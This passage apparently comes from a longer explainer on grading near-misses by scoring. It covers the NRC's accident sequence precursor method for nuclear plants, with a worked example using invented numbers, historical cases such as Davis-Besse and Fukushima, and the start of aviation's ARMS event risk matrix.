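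Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2021), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, describe precursor analysis as calculating the remaining distance to core damage. Analysts treat whatever failed during the event as failed and give everything else its usual chance of failing, so a generator that started is still counted as having some chance of not starting. This guards against grading an event by its outcome. In July 2024, for example, Unit 1 of the South Texas plant lost outside power. The reactor shut down, and its generators and backup pumps started automatically. The event still scored 4 × 10⁻⁶, or four in a million, in Hunter's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), because such equipment does not always start.

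Analysts may also have to imagine the whole plant in different circumstances. In September 1979 a cable that fell during Hurricane David cut outside power to a reactor at St. Lucie in Florida, and one of the generators failed to start. The reactor was already cold and shut down, but the analysts assumed a 75 per cent chance that the same thing could have happened with the reactor at power, and scored the event 3 × 10⁻³. The score is proportional to that assumed probability.

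### The thresholds

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, the agency's public guide to the scheme, sets three levels, which apply to both measures.

| CCDP or ΔCDP of at least | In words | The NRC's term |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | one in a million | precursor |
| 10⁻⁴ | one in 10,000 | important precursor |
| 10⁻³ | one in 1,000 | significant precursor, which the agency reports to Congress |

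The agency's list of significant precursors has more than 50 entries, but only four date from after 1990. The latest is the corroded reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002. The highest score on the list is 0.4, for a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975. An engineer started the fire while using a candle to look for air leaks, and it disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling. Three Mile Island is not on the list because it ended in core damage, so it no longer counted as a precursor.

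At many plants, initiating events must meet a threshold above 10⁻⁶ to be counted. Any reactor occasionally loses its feedwater, the flow that normally carries heat away, or its condenser, which turns used steam back into water. Analysts calculate the plant's CCDP for each loss, assuming that the crew cannot reverse it and that all the safety equipment works. If the larger CCDP is above 10⁻⁶, it becomes the plant's threshold for initiating events. Since 1988, this rule has kept uncomplicated shutdowns out of the count.

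The floor can also exclude more complicated events. On 21 March 2024 a main transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and burned for 41 minutes. The fire wrecked a second transformer, so half of the safety equipment had to run on a diesel generator. The plant also lost automatic feedwater control. Too much water flowed in, and the reactor cooled so quickly that pressure fell low enough to trigger emergency injection. Hunter gives the event a CCDP of 6 × 10⁻⁶. Waterford's floor is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the event did not count as a precursor, although the loss of power at South Texas did with a lower score.

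With the floor, analysts don't have to study every ordinary shutdown. But plants where ordinary disturbances are more dangerous have a higher floor, so more of their events go uncounted. Comparisons between events should therefore use their scores, not only whether each was a precursor.

### Reports and screening

The method starts with licensee event reports, which federal rules require plant operators to submit when certain things go wrong. Because filing is compulsory and the rules define what counts, the reports don't depend on people's willingness to come forward, as ASRS reports do. They still have gaps, since plants don't usually have to report the failure of a single "train", one of several parallel sets of equipment that can each do the same job. The ASP programme also leaves out security events.

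The Idaho National Laboratory screens the reports under contract to the NRC. A report goes forward if it meets at least one of five criteria:

- The reactor shut down unexpectedly and there was a complication, such as control rods that failed to insert or a backup pump that was out for maintenance.
- The shutdown involved a disturbance that is known to be able to lead to core damage, such as a loss of outside power or a leak of coolant.
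- One or more trains of a major safety system could not have done their job.
- The plant's own analysts put the CCDP or ΔCDP at 10⁻⁶ or more.
- The reviewers judge from experience that the event could have led to core damage.

About 85 per cent of reports meet none of these and drop out. The last criterion lets the reviewers keep an event that nobody foresaw when writing the other four.

An analyst then examines the remaining events, often with a quick calculation on pessimistic assumptions. If even that result is below the threshold, the event needs no detailed analysis. The analyst can also dismiss an event if the equipment was damaged but would still have worked, or if it was out of service for less time than the plant's operating rules allow.

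Hunter's report includes cases of both. At Dresden in Illinois, staff found air in the pipes of a system that injects water at high pressure. An engineering study later showed that the system would have worked despite the air, so the analyst dropped the case. At Hatch in Georgia, electronic noise from a failed circuit card shut off the same kind of system for about four hours. The rules allow the system to be out for 14 days, and its main substitutes remained available.

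At Watts Bar in May 2024, one of two trains for removing heat from the reactor was out for planned maintenance when a control room operator closed the wrong valve and disabled the other. The operator reopened it four minutes later. NRC inspectors rated the error as of very low safety significance, and the ASP analysts accepted that rating. The arithmetic supports it, since ΔCDP grows in proportion to the length of the outage and four minutes is very short. However, the formula uses the outage's actual length and doesn't account for how likely a longer one was. If the valve had stayed closed for four days, the score would have been about 1,440 times higher. A grader who sees a low ΔCDP for a short outage should find out whether an alarm, a procedure or chance ended it.

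### The model of the plant

For the remaining events, the analysts use a computer model of the plant involved. The NRC has a Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) model for each plant.

Ayoub and colleagues, at ETH Zürich, built simpler models that each represent a class of reactor. In these models, each initiating event has an event tree, which branches wherever a safety function could succeed or fail. After a loss of outside power, the first branch might be whether the generators supply electricity, and the next whether the crew restores power from the grid in time. Every path through the tree ends either in core damage or in a reactor that is stable and safe within 24 hours. Behind each branch is a fault tree, which lists the broken parts, human errors and maintenance work that could disable that function. The team's model of a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, has 11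 event trees, 77 fault trees and 249 basic events such as "pump fails to start". These combine into more than two million cut sets, which are sets of failures that together would damage the core.

The analyst first works out what happened at the plant and compares it with the model, adding detail where the model is too coarse. Then the analyst changes the model's basic events to match what happened. If generator B was broken, the analyst changes the event "generator B fails" from a small probability to TRUE, and the software recalculates the chance of core damage.

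The result covers only the hazards in the model. The NRC's models have covered earthquakes at every plant since the end of 2017, and analysts have included high winds since 2020, but most of the models still lack internal fires and floods. For those, the analyst makes a rough judgement from the plant's other risk studies. If a backup pump is out of order, for example, the fires that matter are those that would destroy the other equipment able to do its job. A fire that would have destroyed the pump itself adds nothing to the risk of the outage, because the pump was already unusable.

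### A worked example with invented numbers

This example uses invented, round numbers and a plant much simpler than a real one. The plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. It has two diesel generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps, and each fails with a probability of 0.03 when needed. Of those failures, 5 per cent come from a common cause, such as bad fuel, that disables both generators. If both fail, the only remaining defence is a steam-driven pump, which fails with a probability of 0.05. If that fails too, the core is damaged.

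The invented figures are realistic in two respects. Ayoub and colleagues use US data that imply about 0.031 losses of outside power per reactor per year, and they let the common-cause share of failures range from 2 to 20 per cent.

**If power is lost while both generators are in working order**, the probability that both then fail from a common cause is 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015. Each can also fail independently with a probability of 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0285, so the probability that both do is 0.0285² = 0.0008. The total is 0.0023. Multiplying by 0.05 for the last defence gives a CCDP of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which makes the event an important precursor even if everything worked on the day. Ignoring the common cause would give 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, less than half as much.

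Suppose that power is lost when one generator has already failed, and investigators have traced that failure to a fault specific to that generator. The other generator then has its usual chance of failing, and the CCDP is 0.03 × 0.05 = 1.5 × 10⁻³, which makes the event a significant precursor.

If power is lost and one generator has failed for an unknown reason, there is a 5 per cent chance that the same cause has disabled the second. Otherwise, the second fails separately with a probability of 0.0285. The chance of losing the second generator is therefore 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0285 = 0.077, and the CCDP is about 3.9 × 10⁻³. This is more than twice the score for the same equipment failures when a shared cause has been ruled out, so an investigation that rules one out can legitimately lower the grade.

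In this case, one generator is out for 90 days and the plant does not lose power. At 0.03 losses of power a year, the expected number in 90 days is 0.03 × 90/365 = 0.0074. The conditional core damage probability (CCDP) for each loss of power is 1.5 × 10⁻³ with one generator out, against 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ normally. The increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) is therefore 0.0074 × (0.0015 − 0.00012), or about 10⁻⁵. If the generator's failure might have had a shared cause, the ΔCDP would be about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵.

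The same broken generator scores about 150 times higher if the grid happens to fail while the generator is out of order. Both scores are correct, because they describe different events. But two plants with equally poor maintenance could receive these two scores just because a thunderstorm cut off grid power to one of them. The score measures how close an event came to core damage, and it is a poor measure of how well the plant was run.

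One real case on the NRC's list resembles the example. In February 1996, transformer faults cut off outside power to Unit 2 of the Catawba plant in South Carolina, and one of the unit's two generators could not supply its part of the plant until operators closed a breaker 2 hours and 25 minutes later. The analysts scored the event 2 × 10⁻³. The 2024 loss of power at South Texas, with no generator reported broken, scored about a thirtieth of what the invented plant would have received, because a real plant has more defences than the example.

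### Credit for recovery

The analysts first calculate the score assuming the crew repairs none of the most important failures. They then consider how the crew could have restored the lost function another way or repaired the broken part.

Plants have an interest in claiming such credit, so the NRC sets conditions. Its example is a reactor that shuts down while one train of its auxiliary feedwater, a backup cooling supply, is unavailable. The operator says that the crew could have used a separate standby system. The analysts will count the standby system only if the plant can document that:

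- the system appears in the plant's safety analysis or its own risk model, and there is a clear diagram of it;
- written procedures for using it in such a situation existed at the time;
- the operators had trained on it before the event;
- earlier analyses show that there would have been enough time;
- using it would not have made matters worse, for example by occupying the people who would otherwise have been repairing the failed train.

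The analysts disregard anything that was not in place when the event occurred, which separates safeguard successes from lucky escapes. An improvised rescue does not improve the score, even if it prevented an accident, because nobody had planned it or can rely on it happening again.

Recovery credit can easily move an event across a threshold. Suppose that, in the example with one generator already failed, the crew had a 50% chance of restarting it in time. The CCDP falls from 1.5 × 10⁻³ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the event is no longer a significant precursor. But the chance of success is hard to know. Ayoub and colleagues vary the probability that operators fail to recover a generator from 0.08 to 0.8. With the example's invented numbers, that range gives a CCDP between 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.2 × 10⁻³.

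### Overlapping outages

Two faults that are each tolerable alone can be dangerous together. When the outages of two pieces of safety equipment overlap, even partly, the NRC calls this a "windowed event", whether the equipment had failed or was out for planned maintenance. Analysts search the plant's other reports for overlaps, going up to a year back.

Suppose that in the invented plant the second generator was under maintenance for 7 of the 90 days when the first was broken. For the other 83 days, the same calculation as before gives 0.9 × 10⁻⁵. During the 7 days, only the last defence could have prevented core damage after a loss of power, so the ΔCDP for that week is 0.03 × 7/365 × (0.05 − 0.00012), or 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. The total is 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, about three-quarters of which comes from the 7 days when both generators were unavailable.

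Some overlaps are discovered only afterwards. In September 1984 an operator's error shut down a reactor at LaSalle in Illinois. Later the same day a test showed that one backup cooling system did not work, and nine days after the shutdown staff found that a second cooling system did not work either. Both may already have been broken at the moment of the shutdown, although the reactor did not need them. The analysts scored the event 2 × 10⁻³. Anyone grading it on the evening of the shutdown would have judged it much less serious.

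Planned maintenance can be counted twice, because the models already include some time when equipment is out for servicing. For a diesel generator this is 1.48 per cent of the time, or about 32 hours in three months. If one generator was broken for three months and the other was under maintenance for 15 hours of that period, the model's allowance already covers the overlap and the analyst makes no adjustment. If the first was broken for 15 days and the second was under maintenance for seven of them, the allowance is about 5 hours but the actual overlap was 168, so the analyst splits the period in two. (The NRC's worked example gives the allowance as 2.5 hours, which is the figure for seven days, not 15, but the conclusion is the same.) The analyst sets "the other is under maintenance" to FALSE for the eight days with only one generator out and to TRUE for the seven days of overlap, then adds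 the two results to get the score.

The search misses some overlaps. Many single-train failures never produce a report, although inspectors' records and conversations with NRC regional staff identify some of them. When a later report reveals an overlap, the analysts don't redo the finished analysis, and they account for the overlap only if the later report itself passes the screening.

### Sensitivity checks and review

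A score can depend heavily on a number that nobody knows well, so analysts are supposed to identify the main uncertainties and, where they can, rerun the calculation with different values. In the invented plant, the common-cause share is an obvious number to vary. The table shows the CCDP after a loss of power for three values of that share, covering the range that Ayoub and colleagues use.

| Common-cause share of generator failures | Both generators in order | One failed, cause possibly shared |
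|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 5 per cent | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |
| 20 per cent | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |

If both generators are working, the event is an important precursor under the 5 per cent assumption but not under the 2 per cent one. If one has failed, the event is a significant precursor under all three assumptions. The second conclusion is easier to defend, and a grader should say so.

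The example also treats the steam-driven pump as independent of the generators. Ayoub and colleagues point out that poor procedures, a weak safety culture or a design mistake can affect several systems at once, sometimes the whole plant, and that risk models typically leave this out. They include a small allowance for such shared causes, between 0.02 and 2 per cent of a system's failures, based on the events in their database.

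After the calculation, a second analyst and the branch head review every case that passed the first screening, including those that fell below the threshold. Division managers also review every precursor. The NRC then sends each precursor analysis to the plant's operator, who has 30 days to comment on the facts, assumptions and results. Until 2024 it sent only analyses that scored 10⁻⁴ or more. Operators have access to the same model of their plant, so they can rerun the calculation, and the NRC generally expects documents supporting any proposed change. If the operator does not reply, the analysis becomes final. The NRC publishes the final analysis and sends it to the operator, who can use it when training staff or changing procedures.

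This care takes time, so when the NRC has to decide within days how large an inspection team to send, its staff make a separate, rapid estimate from what they know. The ASP analysts can wait for inspection results and engineering studies, and they include everything that was wrong at the time, regardless of who was to blame.

That last point separates them from the agency's inspection programme, which rates only what an operator did wrong and gives the result as a colour. In 2023 an emergency generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. The inspectors at first thought the operator was at fault, but a review found that it was not, so the ASP staff had no rating to adopt. They did their own analysis and found a ΔCDP of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for one reactor and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the other, so both counted as precursors even though poor performance did not explain them.

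### The results for 2024

American plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. The first screening removed 141, and analysts found that 16 of the remaining 24 were not precursors. The other eight produced nine precursors, because one generator failure at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania counted for both reactors there. A tenth precursor, a generator that failed during a test at Waterford, came from an inspection finding and had no event report. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026), released on 16 June 2026, should include the count for 2025.

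None of the 2024 precursors came near the top of the scale. The inspection programme rated seven of the ten White, meaning a risk between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. The analysts scored two others themselves, at 4 × 10⁻⁶ and, provisionally, 3 × 10⁻⁶. The Waterford rating was still preliminary when Hunter's report appeared in April 2025.

Eight of the ten were degraded conditions with no initiating event, and six of these involved a faulty emergency generator. The generators had been unreliable for between 93 and 274 days before the plants fixed them, so the 90 days in the worked example is slightly shorter than any of these. The cause at Catawba was a failed controller on a ventilation damper in the generator's room, and at FitzPatrick in New York it was a leaking gasket in the oil system. Plants rarely need this equipment, so they may find ordinary faults like these only by testing or inspection.

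There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Only two, both losses of outside power, reached 10⁻⁴, and they made up about 65 per cent of the decade's precursor risk. Hunter finds no statistically significant trend in the overall rate over the decade. Generator failures are less reassuring. They accounted for 16 precursors in the last three years, matching the record set from 1990 to 1992, although their trend is not statistically significant either.

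## How well the nuclear scores have held up

Nobody can directly check an individual precursor score, because the accident it describes did not happen. One indirect test is whether events that later proved to be warnings received high scores at the time. The other is to add up many scores and compare the total with the number of accidents. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is useful for the first test, because in 1977 it had a forerunner of the Three Mile Island accident and in 2002 it had the worst American near-miss of the past 30 years.

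### Davis-Besse, 1977

On 24 September 1977 the new Davis-Besse plant was running at about 9 per cent power when a false signal shut a valve, and one of the two steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, lost its feedwater. The reactor's water heated up and expanded. A relief valve opened nine times in quick succession to let off the pressure and then stuck open, so the reactor steadily lost cooling water. The introduction to an account by Davis-Besse's shift supervisor, Derivan, in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* says the event began almost exactly as the Three Mile Island accident did 18 months later. The two reactors were also nearly identical, as Devanney points out in *A Little Background*.

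Emergency pumps started automatically. A gauge seemed to show that the system had plenty of water, so the operators shut the pumps off, although water was still escaping. After about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open, and they closed another one behind it. The fuel was undamaged, partly because a new reactor at low power gives off little heat after it shuts down. At Three Mile Island, where the reactor had been near full power, the operators made the same mistake with the pumps and did not stop the leak for more than two hours.

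Some people saw the danger. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote a memo in February 1978 proposing a rule for when operators could stop the pumps. They would have to wait until a second set of pumps had delivered a larger, stable flow for ten minutes, or until pressure and temperature were back to normal. Dunn called the problem "a very serious matter" in the memo, which the staff of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reprinted. Another department worried that the rule might cause other problems. Nobody resolved its concern, and the company sent its customers no new instruction before the accident. James Creswell, an inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also pressed his agency about Davis-Besse and reached two of its commissioners six days before the meltdown.

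NRC's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*, a staff memo from July 1979, responds to newspaper reports that the company's analyses, passed on in time, might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident or greatly reduced its severity. Nobody had yet scored the 1977 event. When analysts later did, it ranked near the bottom of their list.

### The first study

J. W. Minarick and C. A. Kukielka, two contractors, began work in June 1979, less than three months after the Three Mile Island meltdown. For their 1982 report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, they screened summaries of about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. They picked 529 for detailed review, classed 169 as precursors and gave 52 of these a probability of core damage of at least one in 1,000.

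They then used the scores to estimate how often American reactors suffered core damage. The method is to add the scores and divide by the years of operation:

accident rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

Here each p is the conditional probability of core damage for one event, and T is the total operating time of all the reactors, 432 reactor-years. Two events that each had a one-in-ten chance of ending in an accident count as 0.2 of an accident. This lets analysts estimate a rate from many near-misses instead of waiting for accidents.

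The estimated frequency of core damage was between 1.7 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, or one accident in roughly 220 to 590 years of reactor operation. With some 70 reactors running in the United States, that meant one every three to eight years. The risk assessments published by then averaged about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, between one-sixth and one-fifteenth of that estimate.

The NRC's current list of significant precursors shows where the upper figure came from. Three Mile Island counts as 1, because the core damage happened. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry adds 0.4, and a 1978 failure at Rancho Seco in California adds 0.3. The Rancho Seco failure began with a dropped light bulb, which knocked out instruments and left the operators believing that a steam generator had enough water when it was boiling dry. The other 39 events of those years add 0.3 together. The total is about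 2.0, which divided by 432 gives 4.6 × 10⁻³.

### The industry's answer

The NRC sent a summary to the boards deciding on reactor licences. Purple (1982), in *Board Notification*, warned them that the estimate was much higher than those of past studies and did not represent the agency's position. Purple added that changes the NRC had already required should remove about 85 per cent of the risk.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the power companies founded after Three Mile Island, reviewed the study and concluded in September 1982 that the estimate was 30 times too high. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), the NRC research director's account of the dispute, describes how INPO reached that conclusion.

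- It counted reactor-years into 1982 but no precursors from the years after 1979.
- It credited the plants with improvements made after Three Mile Island and other serious events.
- It gave operators more credit for improvising, and argued that the study's event trees did not reflect the plants' actual equipment.
- It rejected some events as irrelevant.

Adding years without adding their events was wrong because it lowers the rate regardless of actual safety. Crediting later improvements is reasonable in a forecast, but the study was describing 1969 to 1979. Applied to that decade, INPO's figure gives about 0.06 expected core damage accidents, and there was one.

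INPO had a stronger case on how the study treated operators. Minarick and Kukielka had weighted each system failure at 0.1 if the crew could easily have fixed it from the control room, 0.5 if they could have fixed it at the equipment, and 1 if they could not have fixed it in time. For some failures that the study had weighted at 1, INPO used 0.5, 0.1 or even 0.01. Both sides relied on engineers' judgement, and changing a single weight could change a score a hundredfold. The NRC has since required written procedures and prior training before it credits a crew with being able to fix a failure, which leaves less room for such disagreements.

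After the reviews, the contractors lowered their range slightly, to between 1.3 × 10⁻³ and 3.5 × 10⁻³.

### Counting the same accident twice

The statistical objection was more serious than INPO's. The formula assumes that each possible accident enters the sum once, but an accident usually needs two things to go wrong together, and the analysts scored both.

Suppose a group of reactors runs for 1,000 reactor-years and loses outside power 100 times. The backup supply is out of order 1 per cent of the time, or 10 reactor-years in all, and an accident happens if outside power fails during one of those outages. The expected number of accidents is 100 × 0.01 = 1. An analyst who scores every loss of power gives each an accident probability of 0.01, for a total of 1. An analyst who scores every outage of the backup multiplies 10 reactor-years by 0.1 losses of power a year, and also gets 1. Either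 total is correct by itself, but adding them gives 2, which counts the same expected accident twice.

The NRC asked the American Statistical Association, among others, to review the method, according to the NRC's *Proposed Minutes for the ACRS Subcommittee Meeting on Reliability and Probabilistic Assessment* (1983), which records a meeting of the agency's outside safety advisers. At that meeting, an NRC staff member proposed sorting the events into precursors and "complementary" events to remove the overlap from the sum.

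The same person objected to the weight of 1 for Three Mile Island. An event with a true accident probability of p adds p to the sum if no accident follows and 1 if one does. On average it adds p × 1 + (1 − p) × p, which for a small p is almost 2p, so mixing scores with outcomes nearly doubles the estimate. Scoring the accident as if nobody knew how it ended avoids this. Without the weight of 1 for Three Mile Island, the total for 1969 to 1979 falls from 2.0 to a little over 1.0, and the rate falls to about 2.4 × 10⁻³.

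That total is consistent with the one core damage accident in the period, but a single accident is weak evidence. There would still have been about a 10 per cent chance of at least one accident if the true expected number had been 0.1, and a 20 per cent chance of one or none if it had been 3. The study's preface gives the possible error as a factor of two or three in one direction and 10 to 100 in the other.

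The longer record supports the lower estimates to within an order of magnitude. A follow-up study with the same title, *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, covered 58 events from 1980 and 1981 with improved methods. Minogue gives a preliminary rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for those two years. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core damage events worldwide in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. These figures cover different reactors and periods, so the agreement is only rough.

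### Ranking events is safer than estimating a rate

Minogue considered the ranking of events the most reliable product of the programme and the core damage rate the least reliable. Analysts can observe a failed pump, but each further step towards core damage depends more on calculation, and the data behind those calculations were thin. The study's failure rate for auxiliary feedwater, for example, came from eight events. In *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) also accepted the ranking as reasonable, but called the rate an "indicator" of past performance that people should not use to predict accidents. These reviewers worked for the same company as Minarick and Kukielka, who wrote the study, and Minogue was an NRC director. They had different reasons to defend the study, yet both he and the reviewers trusted its ranking more than its rate.

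The ranking also missed some events. When the contractors reread a tenth of the report summaries, they found four more potential precursors and estimated that the first search had caught 83 per cent of the potential precursors. The more telling failure was the low score for the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in September 1977, which got 10⁻³ and came 44th of the 52 significant events. Three months later, both of the plant's emergency feedwater pumps were out of order during a test, and that event scored 3 × 10⁻², 30 times higher.

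At the 1983 meeting, the NRC staff member asked why an event so similar to Three Mile Island had scored so low. Minarick replied that the plant's report had not included enough detail about the reduced flow from the emergency pumps. The analysts therefore scored a stuck valve with little information about the operators' mistake that made it dangerous. Graders can avoid this problem by asking what people did during an event as well as which equipment failed.

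A fuller report would have solved only part of the problem, because a score measures the danger at one plant on one day. This was a new reactor at low power, and the lesson mattered most to similar plants at full power. Minogue describes another case, in June 1980, when a reactor at Browns Ferry failed to shut down on command. The event scored only about 3 × 10⁻⁴, mainly because the last successful shutdown had been recent, but Minogue still considered it important because of what it revealed about the shutdown system.

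### Davis-Besse, 2002

Control rods move in and out of a reactor vessel through nozzles in its lid. In early 2001 inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of these nozzles. A nozzle that broke off would leave a hole in the reactor. That August the NRC asked the plants at greatest risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year.

FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. The NRC's staff drafted an order that would have closed the plant, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February. The agency's inspector general later criticised the decision and found that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had influenced it.

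In early March, with the plant shut, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a cavity in the lid beside it. Over several years, cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through the crack and left acid on the lid. The acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only the vessel's stainless-steel lining, less than a centimetre thick, at the bottom of the cavity. The lining had begun to bulge but had contained the reactor's pressure, about 150 times that of the atmosphere, although it was designed only to protect the steel from corrosion.

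By the definitions used here, this was a lucky escape. The planned barriers were the thick steel, the inspections that should have found the leak, and the regulator's deadline. All of them had failed or slipped, and the lining held in the reactor's pressure, which it was not designed to do.

The eventual score was 6 × 10⁻³, the highest since 1991. The NRC published a preliminary version in September 2004, two and a half years after the discovery, so it could not help the agency choose a date in the autumn of 2001. At that time the agency was considering whether a cracked nozzle might break, and neither the plant's staff nor the NRC knew about the cavity. Even a careful analysis could not have produced the later score using a model that treated the lid as sound.

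The score also covers faults other than the hole. If the lining had burst, pumps would have replaced the lost water, first from a tank and then from a sump in the floor of the reactor building. Later checks at Davis-Besse showed that debris could have clogged the screen over the sump and that the high-pressure pumps might have failed while recirculating that water. The NRC's analysis combined these faults with the cracks and the corrosion. An analyst who scored the hole alone, assuming that the emergency cooling worked as designed, would have reached a lower figure. Graders should therefore record which faults an early grade includes and reopen the grade if others are found.

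### A few events carry most of the risk

Of the 57 entries on the NRC's list of significant precursors, 41 date from 1969 to 1979 and 12 from the 1980s. Seven come from Davis-Besse, including one in 1985 when the plant lost its feedwater, an operator's error cut off the emergency supply, and the relief valve stuck open again. The table groups the entries by score and adds up the scores in each group.

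| Score | Events | Sum of scores | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | 2 | 0.70 | about two-thirds |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 12 | 0.23 | about a fifth |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 43 | 0.13 | about an eighth |

Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco together carry more risk than the other 55 events combined. The same pattern appears in recent data, at much lower levels of risk. In Hunter's figures for 2015 to 2024, two losses of outside power dominated the total. On average, each carried as much risk as about 67 of the other 72 precursors.

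A count of events is therefore a poor measure of risk. Preventing the 37 least serious precursors of that decade would have halved the count but removed less than 18 per cent of the risk. If the industry had instead prevented only the two largest, the risk would have fallen by about 65 per cent and the count from 74 to 72. The same would be true of a yearly tally of AI incidents if their severity varied as widely.

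Alongside its precursor counts, the NRC publishes an index that adds up the precursors' risk. The index shows no significant trend over the decade, but because it depends on two events, only a very large change in safety would produce one. In the 1970s and 1980s the screening criteria usually left out failures of safety equipment when a duplicate still worked, so the NRC considers its precursor counts for those years too low. But the simplified calculations it used until 1992 may have made some scores too high.

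Scoring can understate important events, as the low score for the 1977 valve shows. It makes sense for investigators to spend most of their time on the few events with the largest scores, while someone also reads the low-scoring events for failures that nobody had seen before.

### Fukushima and the hazards outside the model

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The running reactors shut down and the emergency generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the site, which was prepared for a wave less than half that height. It flooded generators and the electrical equipment that distributed their power, and three reactor cores melted. One air-cooled generator, at Unit 6, kept working and helped save Units 5 and 6.

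The invented plant in the previous section had a 0.0023 chance of losing both generators after a power loss, common causes included. If one in every 100 power losses there came with a flood that disabled both, that chance would rise to 0.0123, more than five times as high, although each generator would be just as reliable in its monthly tests. If the model omitted floods, every score for a broken generator or a lost power line would leave out that part of the danger.

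For decades, the NRC's precursor analyses left out earthquakes, fires and floods unless one had actually shut down a reactor or the fault concerned protection against that hazard, such as a damaged fire barrier. That changed for earthquakes only in 2018, seven years after Fukushima. The NRC still warns that its models of these hazards are probably less mature than its models of failures inside the plant.

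Even without Fukushima, there was evidence that risk models underestimated how often the largest accidents happen. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* compares model results with a database of 99 nuclear events from 1952 to 2009. Events that cost more than a billion dollars had happened about 100 times as often as the models implied. Part of the gap may arise because the database includes lost production and damage to the plant, which a model concerned with harm to the public may leave out. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of 174 nuclear accidents with known costs, attributes about 60 per cent of all the damage since 1946 to Fukushima.

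A score can also miss a danger that its end state leaves out. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) objects that plant risk assessments considered only damage to the reactor core, although the used fuel stored in pools is also a serious health hazard. At Fukushima, the authorities feared for days that the pool at Unit 4 had lost its water. A fault that threatened only such a pool would score zero on a scale that measures core damage.

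## Scoring an event by the barriers left: aviation's method

The nuclear regulator's method needs a computer model of the plant, failure rates for its parts and analysts who can spend months on one event. An airline's safety office has to decide within days which reports to investigate, and the reports range from a cigarette end in a lavatory to a near-collision. Between 2007 and 2010, a working group of airline safety specialists, Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS), built a quicker method. Its users judge how well the remaining barriers protected the flight, without calculating the probability of an accident.

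### Two questions and thirteen numbers

The group named its method Event Risk Classification (ERC). The grader answers two questions about a single event:

1. If the event had become an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been?
2. How effective were the barriers that remained between the event and that accident?

The outcome gives the row of the matrix below, and the remaining barriers give the column.

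| Most credible outcome | Effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic accident (aircraft lost, or three or more deaths) | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2,500 |
| Major accident (one or two deaths, several serious injuries or major damage) | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The grader ignores barriers that had already failed. Chakib (2021), in *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies*, defines the four columns:

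- **Effective:** typically, several good barriers remained.
- **Limited:** the situation was abnormal and harder to manage, but a considerable margin remained.
- **Minimal:** some barriers remained, but together they offered little protection.
- **Not effective:** the accident happened, or only pure luck or exceptional skill prevented it.

A crash that kills everyone on board therefore scores 2,500, and so does an escape from the same crash by pure luck. Dillon and Tinsley's participants treated luck as success, which a grader who follows the matrix cannot do.

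Moving up one row multiplies the score by about five, and moving one column to the right multiplies it by between two and five. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) guide *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) calls the scale exponential and lets an organisation choose other values. Unusual figures such as 21 and 502 give each of the 13 boxes its own number, so anyone who finds a 21 in a database knows that it stands for the major-accident row and the limited-barriers column.

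The matrix also has three colours, which indicate what to do next. A red event needs an immediate in-depth investigation, a yellow one needs further investigation or a fuller risk assessment, and a green one goes into the safety database, where analysts can look for patterns. ICAO allows each organisation to set its own boundaries between the colours.

In *How to Risk Assess Using the New ARMS Methodology*, Nisula (2010) scores a fuel spill that covered about 25 by 5 metres under an Airbus A310 that was ready to leave its stand. The most credible accident was a fire under the aircraft, which Nisula rated as major. Ignition sources were few or forbidden, and the aircraft would have been gone if a fire had started later. The cabin would have kept flames out for a time, and people could have left by some of the exits. Nisula judged these barriers "limited", so the spill scored 21, which is yellow.

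### A credible accident, not the worst one

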